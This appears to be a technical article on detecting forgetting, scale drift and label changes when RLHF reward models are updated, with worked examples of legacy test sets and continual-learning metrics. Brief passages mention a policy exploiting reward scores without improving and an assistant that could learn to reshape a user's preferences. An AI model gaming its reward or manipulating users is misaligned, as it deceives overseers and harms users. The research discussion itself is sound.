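# Measuring forgetting and calibration loss in continually updated reward models

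## What a reward model learns and what an update can damage

A reward model is a neural network that gives a numerical score to a response to a prompt. Developers of language models use these scores as a stand-in for human judgment and train the policy, the model that writes the responses, to score higher. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Policies change, and so does what people want from them, so developers update the reward model with new data, sometimes every week. Each update can undo earlier learning. A reward model may start to rank two medical answers incorrectly after months of ranking them correctly, or it may keep every ranking while its scores double. Both changes affect any policy later trained on the scores, even though the reward model's average accuracy may hardly change.

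### From comparisons to scores

*Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) describes the common reward model design as a Transformer, the architecture behind language models, with an extra output layer that produces a single numerical score. Developers use that score to train policies and to pick the best of several responses a policy has written. The network learns from preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, two responses and a label marking which response a person or another AI system judged better. The labels don't include the correct score for any response, so the network has to infer scores from comparisons alone.

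The link between the two is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It turns a difference in scores into a probability:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, and the sigmoid function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The margin is the score of the preferred response minus the score of the other one, and it is positive when the reward model agrees with the label. The training loss for one pair is

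$$\text{loss} = -\ln \sigma(\text{margin})$$

Suppose someone asks whether two painkillers are safe to take together. The reward model gives 1.6 to the answer labeled as better and 0.4 to the other. The margin is 1.2, so the model assigns the label a probability of σ(1.2) ≈ 0.77, and the loss is about 0.26. If the label favored the other answer, the margin would be −1.2 and the loss about 1.46. Training lowers the loss by pushing the preferred answer's score up and the other one's down. The size of the push is one minus the probability assigned to the label, which is 0.23 in the first case and 0.77 in the second. The push shrinks as the margin grows but never reaches zero, so training can keep widening the gap between two scores that are already in the right order.

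Adding 5 to both scores changes nothing, because only the difference enters the formula. Doubling them to 3.2 and 0.8 keeps the same answer on top but widens the margin to 2.4 and raises the stated probability from 77% to 92%. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) explains that Bradley-Terry probabilities depend on the ratio between reward weights and a "temperature", a number for how consistently people choose, so multiplying the weights and the temperature by the same factor leaves every probability unchanged. An ordinary reward model has no separate temperature, so the scale of its scores alone sets its confidence. Whether 77% or 92% is the right figure is a question of calibration, and depends on how often labels agree with the model on such pairs.

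### Why developers update reward models

The main reason is that the policy changes during training. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that as the policy improves, its responses drift away from the fixed data the reward model was trained on, so the reward model becomes least reliable on the responses that training produces most often. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) adds that this drift can make scores easier to exploit, so that a policy gains reward without getting better.

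Production data give an idea of how fast a reward model becomes outdated. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the reward models behind Meta's social chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. On pairs from recorded conversations, a model with training data up to September 2024 ranked 72.5% of September's pairs correctly, but only 57.2% of October's. On pairs from annotators' live chats, its accuracy fell from 60.8% to 50.3%, which is no better than chance. Prompts and product features changed over the same months, so the policy's drift is probably not the only cause.

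Other updates repair a known fault. Meta's chatbots often answered Hindi speakers in English, and the reward model favoured English responses to Hindi prompts. The team collected extra preference pairs to correct this bias and also changed the chat model's own training data. Together, these changes cut the failure rate from 75% to 1.5%.

The target of training also moves as new subjects and new standards appear. *Beyond Static Models* (2026) points to changing regulations and cultural norms as causes. *CPPO* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of public attitudes during the COVID-19 pandemic, when an answer that matched official policy and common opinion in one phase could conflict with them in the next.

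### How an update reaches old judgments

A reward model computes every score with the same parameters, so a training step that raises the margins of new pairs also shifts the scores of old pairs, and this can make the model worse at judging them. Researchers call such a loss of earlier abilities catastrophic forgetting, even when it is only partial. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports that language models forget much less under reinforcement learning than under supervised training on fixed examples, mainly because reinforcement learning trains them on their own outputs. A standard reward model learns from fixed, labelled comparisons, so its training more closely resembles the supervised case, where forgetting is greater.

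The most direct protection is to retrain on all pairs. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic researchers describe a roughly weekly cycle that ran for about five weeks. Crowdworkers compared responses from the latest policies, and the researchers mixed these comparisons with all the existing ones to train new reward models and policies. This method needs every old pair and a full training run each time. Adding many new pairs of one kind can still weaken the model's judgments of another kind, even though all the old pairs remain in the data. When the researchers trained a reward model on helpfulness comparisons alone, its accuracy on harmlessness was far below chance, and the reverse also held. The effect is larger in small models. When harmlessness was given ten times the weight in the loss, a 13-million-parameter model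 lost 7.4% of its helpfulness accuracy, while a 52-billion-parameter model lost 1.5%.

Full retraining can also go well. Meta's team retrained on all data to date at each round, and accuracy on the September batch went from 72.5% to 71.5%, then to 73.2% and 74.2% by December. Nie and colleagues attribute this to keeping the annotation guidelines almost unchanged, so that old and new labels did not contradict each other. But these figures are averages over whole batches, and accuracy could still have fallen on a small group of judgments within a batch.

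CPPO (continual proximal policy optimisation) was proposed on the grounds that full retraining costs too much and that privacy concerns can make old data unavailable. The alternative is to continue training the existing reward model on new pairs only. Zhang and colleagues tried this on human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. They trained a reward model on 52,243 pairs from a forum about relationships, then on 40,291 pairs from 28 other categories. Accuracy on the relationship test set fell from 74.4% to 69.7%, or about 2,100 more wrong judgments across 45,148 test pairs. With Memory Aware Synapses, which penalises changes to the parameters that mattered most for earlier outputs, accuracy fell only to 72.0%. CPPO's main contribution concerns the policy, but its derivation assumes that the old and new reward models score old prompts about equally, which the 2.4-point drop even with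 this protection calls into question.

Continued training does not always harm a reward model. When Wang and colleagues trained a strong reward model further on a general preference dataset, its average score on six public benchmarks rose from 76.0% to 76.4%. But public benchmarks can miss forgetting, since they may not cover what the model learned in earlier rounds of training.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones, called an adapter, again without old data. *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026) uses LoRA for its reward models partly to limit forgetting. Freezing protects the underlying language model, but further training of the same adapter can overwrite what it learned in an earlier round. *Continual Low-Rank Adapters for LLM-based Generative Recommender Systems* (2025) observes such overwriting in systems that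 recommend products. Stacking a new adapter on top of the old ones leaves the old parameters intact, but the score is computed from the sum of the adapters, so old judgments can still change.

*Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (Bhandari, Fay and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence closer to reward models. The study used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The change in the policy's log-probabilities relative to a fixed reference model acts as an implicit reward, so each pair still has a margin. When an adapter trained on helpfulness was then trained on harmlessness, the share of helpfulness pairs with a positive margin fell from 66.1% to 55.4%, compared with 50% before any training. In the opposite order, the share for harmlessness fell from 67.0% to 61.4%. Other pairs of objectives held steady or improved each other.

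Replay mixes a sample of old pairs into each new round. *COPR* (2024), a method for teaching a policy successive sets of human preferences, stores part of the data from every earlier task for replay. It warns that with DPO, repeated training on the same stored pairs keeps widening their margins, so the model overfits the sample and gets worse on the rest of the old task. The Bradley-Terry loss also rewards wider margins, so a reward model runs a similar risk. COPR avoids the problem by replacing the learned reward with fixed values based on rank, −0.5 and +0.5 for a pair. *LifeAlign* (2025) continued this work with a memory of condensed earlier preferences, also for a policy rather than a reward model.

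An update can use old data without including it in the loss. *HPSv3++* (2026), a reward model for generated images, compares the training gradient from each new batch with one from a batch of old reference data, and removes the part of the new gradient that conflicts with the old. It is unclear how much this would help elsewhere, because Bhandari and colleagues measured the same two gradient directions and found them nearly at right angles in all their settings, including those with clear forgetting. If the gradients barely conflict, removing the conflict changes little of the update.

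Since 2024, many researchers have moved to updating the reward model together with the policy. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) alternates between updating the two, *Cooper* (2025) trains both at once using rule-based answer checks, and *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) adds a lightweight reward-model update to every step of policy training. These methods can run without old preference pairs. Many of them also take their new labels from the reward model's own scores, so errors in those scores can be reinforced. Wang and colleagues show that accuracy can depend heavily on how responses are labeled. Their method labels the policy's responses good or bad by comparing each score with a learned baseline for that prompt, and it raised average benchmark accuracy from 76.0% to 77.3%. When they used the group's mean score as the baseline instead,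 accuracy fell to 68.6%.

An update can also lower accuracy on old pairs while improving the reward model elsewhere. *West-of-N* (2024) used a reward model to pick the best and worst of many responses from the current policy, then trained the next reward model on equal parts of these picks and human comparisons. Repeating this step reduced the accuracy gains on held-out human pairs, but the new models were significantly better at finding good responses among those from the current policy.

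### Four outcomes

An update can do four things to earlier judgments, and they call for different reactions.

The most obvious kind of damage is a lost ordering, where the worse answer scores higher than the better one after the update. If the better painkiller answer now scores 0.5 and the worse one 0.9, the margin has gone from 1.2 to −0.4.

An update can change the scale of a reward model's scores without changing how it ranks answers. Bhandari and colleagues saw something close to this on a safety dataset. After a second stage of training on helpfulness, the average harmlessness margin rose from 14.1 to 16.9, while accuracy barely moved, from 95.6% to 95.9%. Scale matters because developers usually subtract from the reward a penalty for moving away from the policy's starting point. If all scores double and the penalty stays the same, its relative weight halves, and the policy moves further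 than developers planned.

An average can hide a loss confined to one slice, meaning one kind of judgment such as medical safety. If 300 of 10,000 old pairs are medical and accuracy on them drops from 80% to 60%, the model ranks 60 more pairs incorrectly. That lowers overall accuracy by 0.6 points, and 60 corrected judgments about poetry or travel cancel it exactly. One variant that Wang and colleagues tested, which trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring response to each prompt, shows a small version of this pattern. Its average over six benchmarks went from 76.0% to 76.1%, while accuracy rose by 1.4 points on RM-Bench, which tests for subtle errors and stylistic bias, and fell by 1.5 points on JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons. The JudgeBench drop could be due to chance.

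Finally, the change may be intended. One version of Meta's chatbot overused emojis while user engagement fell, and the team revised its annotation guidelines. A reward model that learns the revised guidelines should reverse some of its earlier rankings. Such a reversal looks the same as a lost ordering when measured against the old labels, so someone has to judge the old pair again by the current standard to tell them apart.

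### Why the usual training figures miss the damage

Developers see the loss in every training run, and most also check accuracy on held-out new pairs. When training continues on new data only, neither figure includes old pairs, so both can miss forgetting. In the CPPO experiment, the reward model without protection forgot about twice as much as the protected one but scored slightly higher on the new test set, 75.0% against 74.8%.

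Changes of scale go undetected for a different reason. Accuracy depends only on whether each margin is positive, so doubling all scores leaves it unchanged. The loss does change, but in a way that looks like improvement. Doubling the scores of the painkiller answers cuts the loss from 0.26 to 0.09 without correcting a single judgment. The loss on new pairs also doesn't show how the scale has changed on old prompts.

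Replay and full retraining include old pairs in the training loss, but the loss is an average over all pairs. The 300 medical pairs would make up 3% of a training set of 10,000, so a moderate decline on them would be hard to notice in that average. The network has also trained on those pairs, so it may fit them closely and still misjudge similar questions it has not seen.

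## Building a test set of earlier judgments

To measure what an update has damaged, developers need old preference pairs that the reward model never saw in training. A legacy set is a collection of such pairs from one earlier round. Developers keep the set unchanged and use it to test every later version of the model.

### Setting pairs aside

Before each round of training, developers reserve a share of the new comparisons, perhaps a tenth, and keep it out of training in that round and all later ones. If they wait until they suspect forgetting, it is too late to build the test set because the model has already trained on all the old pairs.

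The split between training data and the legacy set should keep all pairs from the same prompt or conversation together. Annotators often compare several responses to one prompt, and in a live chat they may judge a pair at every turn, so the pair from turn five contains the text of the first four turns. If these pairs are divided between the two sets, the model can do well on the held-out ones by memorizing the conversation. Replay makes this worse because each replayed pair reinforces what the model learned about any near-duplicate in the legacy set. Accuracy there can then stay high while accuracy on similar judgments elsewhere falls.

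All pairs from one prompt or conversation therefore go to the same side of the split. Near-duplicates are harder to catch. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual search, which looks for shared n-grams (runs of n consecutive words or word pieces) or shared strings of a fixed length, such as 50 characters. A loose search removes too much, because long prompts share many stock phrases. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) removes a training prompt only if it matches a test prompt exactly after normalisation, or if the two share both n-grams and a specific detail, such as a quoted title or a named entity. This rule removed 27 of 12,999 prompts. Both searches can miss paraphrases, which developers can look for by comparing embeddings (numerical representations of meaning). Nie and colleagues use embeddings to thin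 out similar prompts in Meta's chat data.

Every new batch needs this check against every existing legacy set. When there is a match, developers should remove the training prompt and keep the legacy pair. The template that joins prompt and response and the rule for shortening long conversations should also stay fixed, since changing either can shift the scores. Meta's team keeps its evaluation conversations completely separate from training, but periodically refreshes the prompts on which it compares chat models. A refreshed set reflects current use, but its results are hard to compare from one month to the next, so developers need frozen sets as well.

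Each reward model version then scores both responses in every legacy pair, and developers store both scores with the version's name. A record of only right or wrong rankings would not show changes in the model's confidence. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped 30% of the training labels in four public datasets. The resulting reward models still kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy, but their preference probabilities moved toward 0.5.

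The version from just before the round should also score the new legacy set, as a baseline. Bhandari and colleagues trained a policy on harmlessness and found that its accuracy on helpfulness pairs was 38.1%. Later training on helpfulness raised it to 57.8%. Without the earlier figure, 57.8% would look like a poor result, and readers would miss the gain of almost 20 points.

Sets from different rounds should stay separate, because accuracy on a pooled set can rise while accuracy on one round falls. When Meta added November's data, accuracy on live-chat pairs from all batches together rose from 62.7% to 63.2%, while accuracy on October's pairs fell from 64.4% to 62.4%. That drop is small and may be due to chance.

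### Dividing the set into slices

A random sample of pairs consists mostly of ordinary requests, because they dominate the traffic. If 0.3% of conversations concern medical safety, a random legacy set of 5,000 pairs will contain about 15 medical safety pairs. One changed judgment then moves accuracy on those pairs by almost 7 points, and 15 pairs are too few to distinguish a real loss from chance.

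The remedy is stratified sampling, which fixes the number of pairs from each group in advance. Nie and colleagues select chat data this way. At least 10% of their samples are first turns, no single character supplies more than 3%, and they also control for language, region, purpose and length. A legacy set can use similar quotas and add one for rare, serious cases. The number of pairs each group needs depends on the smallest drop that developers want to detect. To estimate accuracy on real traffic, developers weight each pair by its group's share of traffic divided by its share of the set. If medical pairs make up 0.3% of traffic but 300 of the 5,000 pairs in the set, or 6%, each gets a weight of 0.3/6, or 0.05.

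The most obvious way to divide the set is by domain, such as medicine, law, code, poetry and each supported language. Topics also vary with who writes the prompts. *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (Yeh, Wang et al., 2024) cites evidence that older people talk to chatbots about elections and travel more than younger people do. A set drawn from one group can therefore miss whole subjects.

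Pairs also differ in how much harm an error could cause. A reward model that prefers the duller of two poems does little harm, but one that prefers an answer omitting a dangerous drug interaction could train a policy to omit it too. Someone who knows the domain should rate the potential harm when each pair enters the set, before anyone knows which pairs an updated model will get wrong.

Developers can also divide the test set by the earlier model's margin. With a margin of 0.2, the model gave the label a probability of only 55%, and a tiny change in scores can reverse the order. With a margin of 2, the probability was 88%, so a reversal requires a much larger change. Developers should use margins rather than raw scores for this division, because raw scores can vary with length and topic. Nie and colleagues found that longer conversations got systematically lower scores regardless of difficulty,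 and that choosing prompts by low average score over-represented role-play and romantic chats fourfold. Some margins are also large by luck and will shrink after any retraining. Retraining the old model on the same data with a different random seed shows how much shrinkage to expect.

### Label noise and the accuracy ceiling

People often disagree about which response is better. Shen and colleagues cite agreement rates of 76% for summaries and 73% for general instructions. Even a perfect reward model would therefore have a measured accuracy below 100% on such data.

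How low the ceiling is depends on where the disagreement lies. Let q be the probability that an annotator picks the response most annotators would pick. Two annotators agree if both pick it or neither does:

$$\text{agreement} = q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

If q is the same for every pair, 75% agreement means q ≈ 0.85, and a model that always picks the majority's choice will match 85% of single labels. If half the pairs are clear to everyone and the other half are coin flips, agreement is still 75%, but the ceiling drops to 75%. Any other mixture with 75% agreement has a ceiling between these two figures. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that disagreement concentrates on complex or ambiguous prompts, which would put the ceiling closer to 75%.

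Label noise also inflates the number of lost pairs. If an old label is wrong and the earlier model learned the same mistake, an update that corrects it will appear to have lost a good judgment.

Collecting several labels per pair makes changes in accuracy much easier to detect. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each pair and trained a reward model on the pairs where all three agreed. This left accuracy at 59.0% on a test set with one random label per pair, but raised it from 66.8% to 70.9% on a test set of unanimously labeled pairs. A loss of the same size could also go unnoticed with single labels.

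Annotators can still be unanimous by chance. If any two annotators agree on 75% of pairs, three will be unanimous on 62.5%. If annotators choose at random on half of all pairs, a fifth of the unanimous pairs will be ones where three random choices happened to match. Discarding pairs with split votes also makes the test easier than real use, so it is better to keep them as a separate slice.

Re-annotating a subset shows how much of an apparent loss is real. Suppose new annotators judge 200 lost pairs, agree with the old label on 112 and reverse it on 88. By their judgment, the earlier model was right on 112 of these pairs and the updated model on 88, a net loss of 24 rather than 200. Since the new labels are noisy too, the true difference is probably somewhat larger. Gained pairs need the same check, because wrong labels also inflate their number.

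The new annotators should not see the old label. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes an experiment in which participants failed to notice 91% of the cases where their own stated preference had been secretly swapped. People who miss a swap in their own choice may also accept a stranger's wrong label. AI judges also missed more than half of the swaps once their earlier reasoning was no longer in view. AI judges can still help people re-annotate. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that a language model guided by human-checked examples reproduced a set of verified human labels better than either people or the language model alone.

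Annotators also need more than two options. Yeh and colleagues re-examined pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and let annotators answer "both are good" or "both are bad". Among pairs with low agreement, the disagreement came mostly from different thresholds for the same criterion (37%), different criteria (29%) and subjective questions (28%), and only 2% came from mislabelling. When annotators called both responses bad, it was usually because both contained harmful advice or misinformation. Such pairs are weak evidence of whether a reward model has forgotten anything.

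These findings make automatic estimates of "wrong" labels hard to interpret. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* estimates label noise at 1.4% in one public dataset, 48% in another, and 39% in the Anthropic data that Yeh and colleagues examined. A high figure may reflect real differences of opinion as much as mistakes.

Correcting labels automatically is even riskier. *RLTHF* (2025) trained a reward model on human labels, flipped every label that differed from the model's prediction (25% in one dataset and 20% in another) and treated the result as the truth. Policies trained on the flipped labels did better, so the method may suit training data. In a legacy set it would be circular, because the earlier model would be scored against its own predictions. It would get 100%, and every later change of ordering would count as forgetting.

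The labels also depend on who the annotators are. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed highly inconsistent annotators from two datasets in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, and the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Developers should therefore store each vote with an annotator ID so that they can recompute the labels later. Annotators' standards can also drift without anyone deciding to change them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits to guard against this. One simple calibration task is to have annotators judge the same few dozen pairs every round. If their answers change while the guidelines stay the same, their standards have shifted, and the new training labels probably have too.

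### When the standard has changed

Revised guidelines make some old labels out of date. For example, if a company used to favour answers that refused to discuss medicine doses and now favours answers that give the standard dose with a warning, old labels that prefer the refusal no longer match its guidelines.

To separate such changes from forgetting, developers mark each affected legacy pair as standing, superseded or disputed. A pair is standing if current guidelines still support its label and superseded if they reverse it. A pair is disputed if today's annotators disagree with each other about the label, or if they reverse it even though no guideline has changed.

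The example below uses 1,000 legacy pairs and two possible updates. It counts the judgments that match the old labels.

| Group | Pairs | Before | Update A | Update B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 850 | 680 | 688 | 628 |
| Superseded | 100 | 85 | 15 | 75 |
| Disputed | 50 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| All | 1,000 | 790 (79.0%) | 728 (72.8%) | 728 (72.8%) |

Both updates lower the total score by 6.2 points. Update A follows the new dose rule on 85 of the 100 superseded pairs and gets eight more standing pairs right than before. Update B follows the new rule on only 25 superseded pairs and gets 52 fewer standing pairs right. A developer who looked only at the total would treat the two updates the same, and so would either reject a good one or accept a bad one.

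A single average can still hide forgetting after the old labels are replaced with new ones. An update that learned the rule as well as A but lost as many standing judgments as B would raise accuracy on the revised labels from 72.0% to 73.8%. Standing and superseded pairs therefore need separate accuracy scores, with standing pairs scored against the original labels and superseded pairs against the new ones. Disputed pairs have no reliable label to score against, but a sudden change in how the model orders them is still worth investigating.

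To mark a legacy pair correctly, developers need to know which rules its annotator followed, so each pair should carry the version of the guidelines under which it was labelled. Nathan Lambert's lecture *On "Preferences" and Preference Data* describes the instructions given to annotators as the specification that shapes the labels. When a rule changes, developers search for the pairs it could affect. Nie and colleagues count features such as emojis and length in preferred and rejected responses, and developers could use the same counts to find old pairs that a new rule on emojis might reverse. At least two annotators then judge each of these pairs under the new guidelines, without seeing the old label. Developers mark a pair as superseded only if the annotators agree on the reversal and can name the rule behind it.

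This marking should be finished before anyone sees the updated model's results. Otherwise, a team under pressure to release could dismiss a real loss by calling the pairs the model now gets wrong superseded.

### When only some preferences change

Standards rarely change for everyone at once. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) tested what happens when only some users' preferences change. It used PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people rated responses from 21 language models. A small network learned to predict each person's ratings and choose a response for them. The researchers then inverted some users' ratings, so that each one's favourite response became the worst, and let the network keep learning from the ratings of the responses it chose.

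PEARL tracks the network's estimated certainty about each direction in its internal features. In standard methods of this kind, every observation increases certainty, so the network stops trying alternatives even after a preference has changed. PEARL lowers certainty when a prediction's error exceeds the user's recent average, but only in the direction of the error. The network then tries other responses and learns from the new ratings.

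When half the users' preferences were inverted, PEARL achieved an average rating of 0.641 on a scale from 0 to 1. The same method without this selective forgetting scored 0.616, and a plain version that always chose the response with the highest predicted rating scored 0.601. The best method that relied only on a window of recent observations scored 0.560, barely above random choice at 0.542. When nobody's preferences changed, PEARL scored 0.681 and the plain version 0.684, a difference that could be due to chance.

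Compared with the plain version, PEARL reduced the average shortfall against the best available response from 0.355 to 0.227 for users whose ratings had flipped, but raised it from 0.190 to 0.240 for everyone else. In another analysis in the paper, the methods performed alike on unchanged users, so the size of this increase is unclear. An average over all users could not have revealed it, just as a single legacy score can't separate performance on standing pairs from performance on superseded ones.

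The experiment used a network of about 100,000 parameters, much smaller than a large reward model. It also inverted preferences completely, which seldom happens with real preferences. The researchers knew exactly whose preferences had changed, whereas developers have to find out by asking people again.

### Old labels or new ones

The case for revising labels is strongest where outdated standards do harm. Yeh and colleagues name healthcare, justice and safety as fields where a system that follows old assumptions could have serious consequences. If developers test only against old labels, they may reject the updates that correct those assumptions.

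Earlier judgments are worth keeping because newer preferences aren't automatically better. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food and later tells it to ignore that instruction. The assistant can't satisfy both her earlier and later preferences. The paper calls a situation normatively ambiguous when no single policy is best by every set of preferences the person could come to hold. The system's behaviour can also change those preferences. An assistant trained to maximise Alice's eventual satisfaction might learn to soothe her worries about her health, and she might end up sincerely pleased with it.

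Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards for such cases, including a person's initial preferences, their final ones and those they hold at each moment. All eight have serious flaws. Judging by initial preferences can lock people into views they would have outgrown, while judging by final preferences lets the system shape those preferences without restriction. Regular retraining may not solve the problem, because people whose views the system has changed may ask it to keep behaving the same way. The most cautious standard allows an action only if every version of the person would prefer it to the system doing nothing, which in some settings rules out acting at all.

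The paper is about policies and individual users, but its argument also applies to test labels. Scoring a legacy set only on its original labels makes past judgments the standard, while relabeling it every round makes current judgments the standard, even if the chatbot itself has changed what annotators and users like. Standing pairs largely avoid this problem because their labels are the same under both standards. For the other pairs, someone has to choose which standard to use and explain why.

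Developers can keep the original label and add the new one beside it, with the date, the annotators' votes and the rule that changed. Overwriting the old label has no benefit and makes it impossible to check later whether the revision was justified. Yeh and colleagues also suggest collecting preferences on a fixed set of prompts at regular intervals, which would show when opinions change and how fast.

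### Private sets and public benchmarks

Public benchmarks cost little to run and let developers compare their reward model with others. They also provide an outside check on a company's own labels, which may reflect its annotators' blind spots. But they have three weaknesses as tests of forgetting.

The most basic problem with using a benchmark to measure forgetting is that it may test judgments the model never learned, and so can't forget, while omitting ones it did learn. For example, a benchmark with only English prompts could not show whether Meta's fix for Hindi prompts still worked after the next update.

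*RewardBench* (2024), a widely used benchmark for reward models, contains little human preference data, a limitation the paper acknowledges. Most of its pairs were built semi-automatically and then checked by hand. The paper also leaves open whether scores on the benchmark predict how well policy training goes, which its successor, *RewardBench 2*, examines.

The third weakness is contamination, which can hide forgetting. If benchmark prompts enter the training data in a later round, the score may rise while the model gets worse at similar judgments elsewhere. The *Skywork-Reward* (2024) team retrained its models on 77,000 of the original 80,000 pairs after RewardBench's maintainers told it that about 5,000 prompts in its training data might overlap with the benchmark. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives other cases, including UltraFeedback, a popular preference dataset that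 contained prompts from the TruthfulQA benchmark.

A private legacy set can also leak into the training data through replay or copied prompts, but the company controls that data and can check for leaks. The private set is therefore the better test of forgetting, though a public benchmark can help reveal problems that the company's own data would miss.

### When old data must be deleted

Users may ask a company to delete their conversations, and contracts or privacy rules may limit how long it can keep them. A frozen legacy set then has to shrink, and it becomes misleading to compare the updated model's accuracy on the smaller set with the earlier model's accuracy on the full set. Suppose the earlier model judged 800 of 1,000 pairs correctly, and 100 pairs must be deleted, including 60 that it got right. It was then right on 740 of the remaining 900, or 82.2%. If the updated model gets 81.0%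 on those 900, it has lost 1.2 points, although it seems to have improved on the old 80%. Storing the earlier model's score for each pair makes it easy to recompute its accuracy on the pairs that remain.

A new model can't score a conversation that no longer exists, so keeping the old scores isn't enough. Before the deadline, developers can write new pairs that test the same judgments without reusing anything from the users' messages, and have several annotators label them. If the company may still keep the earlier reward model, it should then use that model to score the replacements as a baseline, and to score the original pairs one last time. If the model's accuracy is 85% on the originals and 97% on the replacements, the replacements are too easy and need more work.

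Deletion must also cover the replay store and any copies of the pairs. Before designing the set, developers should settle whether the company may legally keep scores and votes after the text is deleted. They can also reduce the problem when they collect the data. Meta's pipeline, for example, filters out identifying information before conversations reach annotators, and some of its data comes from staff and contractors who chat with the model to generate it. Legacy pairs from these staff and contractor sessions are less likely to be deleted, but they may not resemble what real users ask.

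## Computing backward transfer and forgetting from accuracy

Once several versions of a reward model have scored the same legacy sets, developers can measure how each update affected earlier judgments. Two measures are common in continual learning, the study of models that learn from one dataset after another. Backward transfer compares the model's current accuracy on an old set with its accuracy right after learning that set. The forgetting measure compares current accuracy with the best accuracy the model ever reached on that set. Both average over all earlier sets, and they can differ considerably for the same update.

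### The accuracy matrix

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, tested a model on every task after each stage of training and arranged the results in a matrix. For a reward model, each task is an update round, and R(i, j) is the accuracy on legacy set j after round i. After three rounds the matrix might look like this:

| | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
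| After round 1 | 0.76 | | |
| After round 2 | 0.79 | 0.78 | |
| After round 3 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

Each column follows one set over time. Accuracy on set 1 rose by 3 points in round 2 and fell by 10 in round 3. The diagonal (0.76, 0.78, 0.80) gives the accuracy on each set just after the model trained on that round's data. The average over all sets so far went from 0.76 to 0.785 and back to 0.76, so a developer who tracked only this average would see no net change.

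The empty cells above the diagonal are for scores on sets from later rounds. The cell just above each diagonal entry is for the previous version's baseline score on the new legacy set. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato use these cells to compute forward transfer, which is a model's accuracy on a new task just before training on it, minus an untrained model's accuracy. An untrained reward model gets about 50% of preference pairs right. Meta's chatbot reward model ranked 57.2% of October's pairs correctly before it had trained on October's data, so its forward transfer was about 7 points.

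Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue in *Forgetting Is Everywhere* that a measure of forgetting must not count justified changes of belief as losses. The matrix should therefore include only standing pairs.

Developers can also test more than once per round, which adds rows to the matrix and turns each column into a learning curve. The extra tests are useful because accuracy on an old task doesn't always fall steadily. In one of Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's experiments, a small network learned to recognise handwritten digits in 20 successive tasks, each with the pixels scrambled differently. Its accuracy on the first task fell from 78% at the start to 52% after the fourth task, then rose to 63% after the fifth, although the network had not seen the first task's data again. By the nineteenth task it was down to 45%. A single test after one round can therefore make forgetting look smaller or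 larger than it will be a round later.

### The two formulas

After T rounds, backward transfer is

$$\text{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\left(R_{T,j} - R_{j,j}\right)$$

For each earlier set, the formula takes the current accuracy and subtracts the accuracy just after that set's round. Backward transfer is the average of these differences. The newest set is left out because it has no later rounds. In the example, set 1 contributes 0.69 − 0.76 = −0.07 and set 2 contributes 0.79 − 0.78 = +0.01, so backward transfer is −0.03.

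Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, start from the highest earlier score instead:

$$F = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\left(\max_{l<T} R_{l,j} - R_{T,j}\right)$$

A positive forgetting value means the model lost accuracy. Accuracy on set 1 peaked at 0.79, so that set contributes 0.10. Set 2 contributes 0.78 − 0.79 = −0.01, assuming the model did no better on it before round 2. Average forgetting is 0.045.

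The two results differ because accuracy on set 1 improved in round 2. Backward transfer excludes that improvement and gives a loss of 7 points, while the forgetting measure includes it and gives a loss of 10. Averaging over two sets halves this 3-point difference, which produces the gap between 0.03 and 0.045.

Both averages combine the latest update's 10-point drop on set 1 with a small gain on set 2, so a reader who sees −0.03 could easily assume a mild loss everywhere. The simplest remedy is to publish the whole matrix. If there is room for only two or three numbers, one of them should be the largest drop on any single set.

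### Choosing the reference point

Chaudhry and colleagues argue that a measure of forgetting should reflect the scores between the first and last measurements. In their example, accuracy on a task goes from 0.7 to 0.8, then to 0.6 and 0.5. Backward transfer compares only the first and last scores, which gives a loss of 0.2, while their measure compares the last score with the highest earlier one, which gives 0.3. Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026) still use this measure in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*, where they call it standard practice and interpret a negative result as positive backward transfer.

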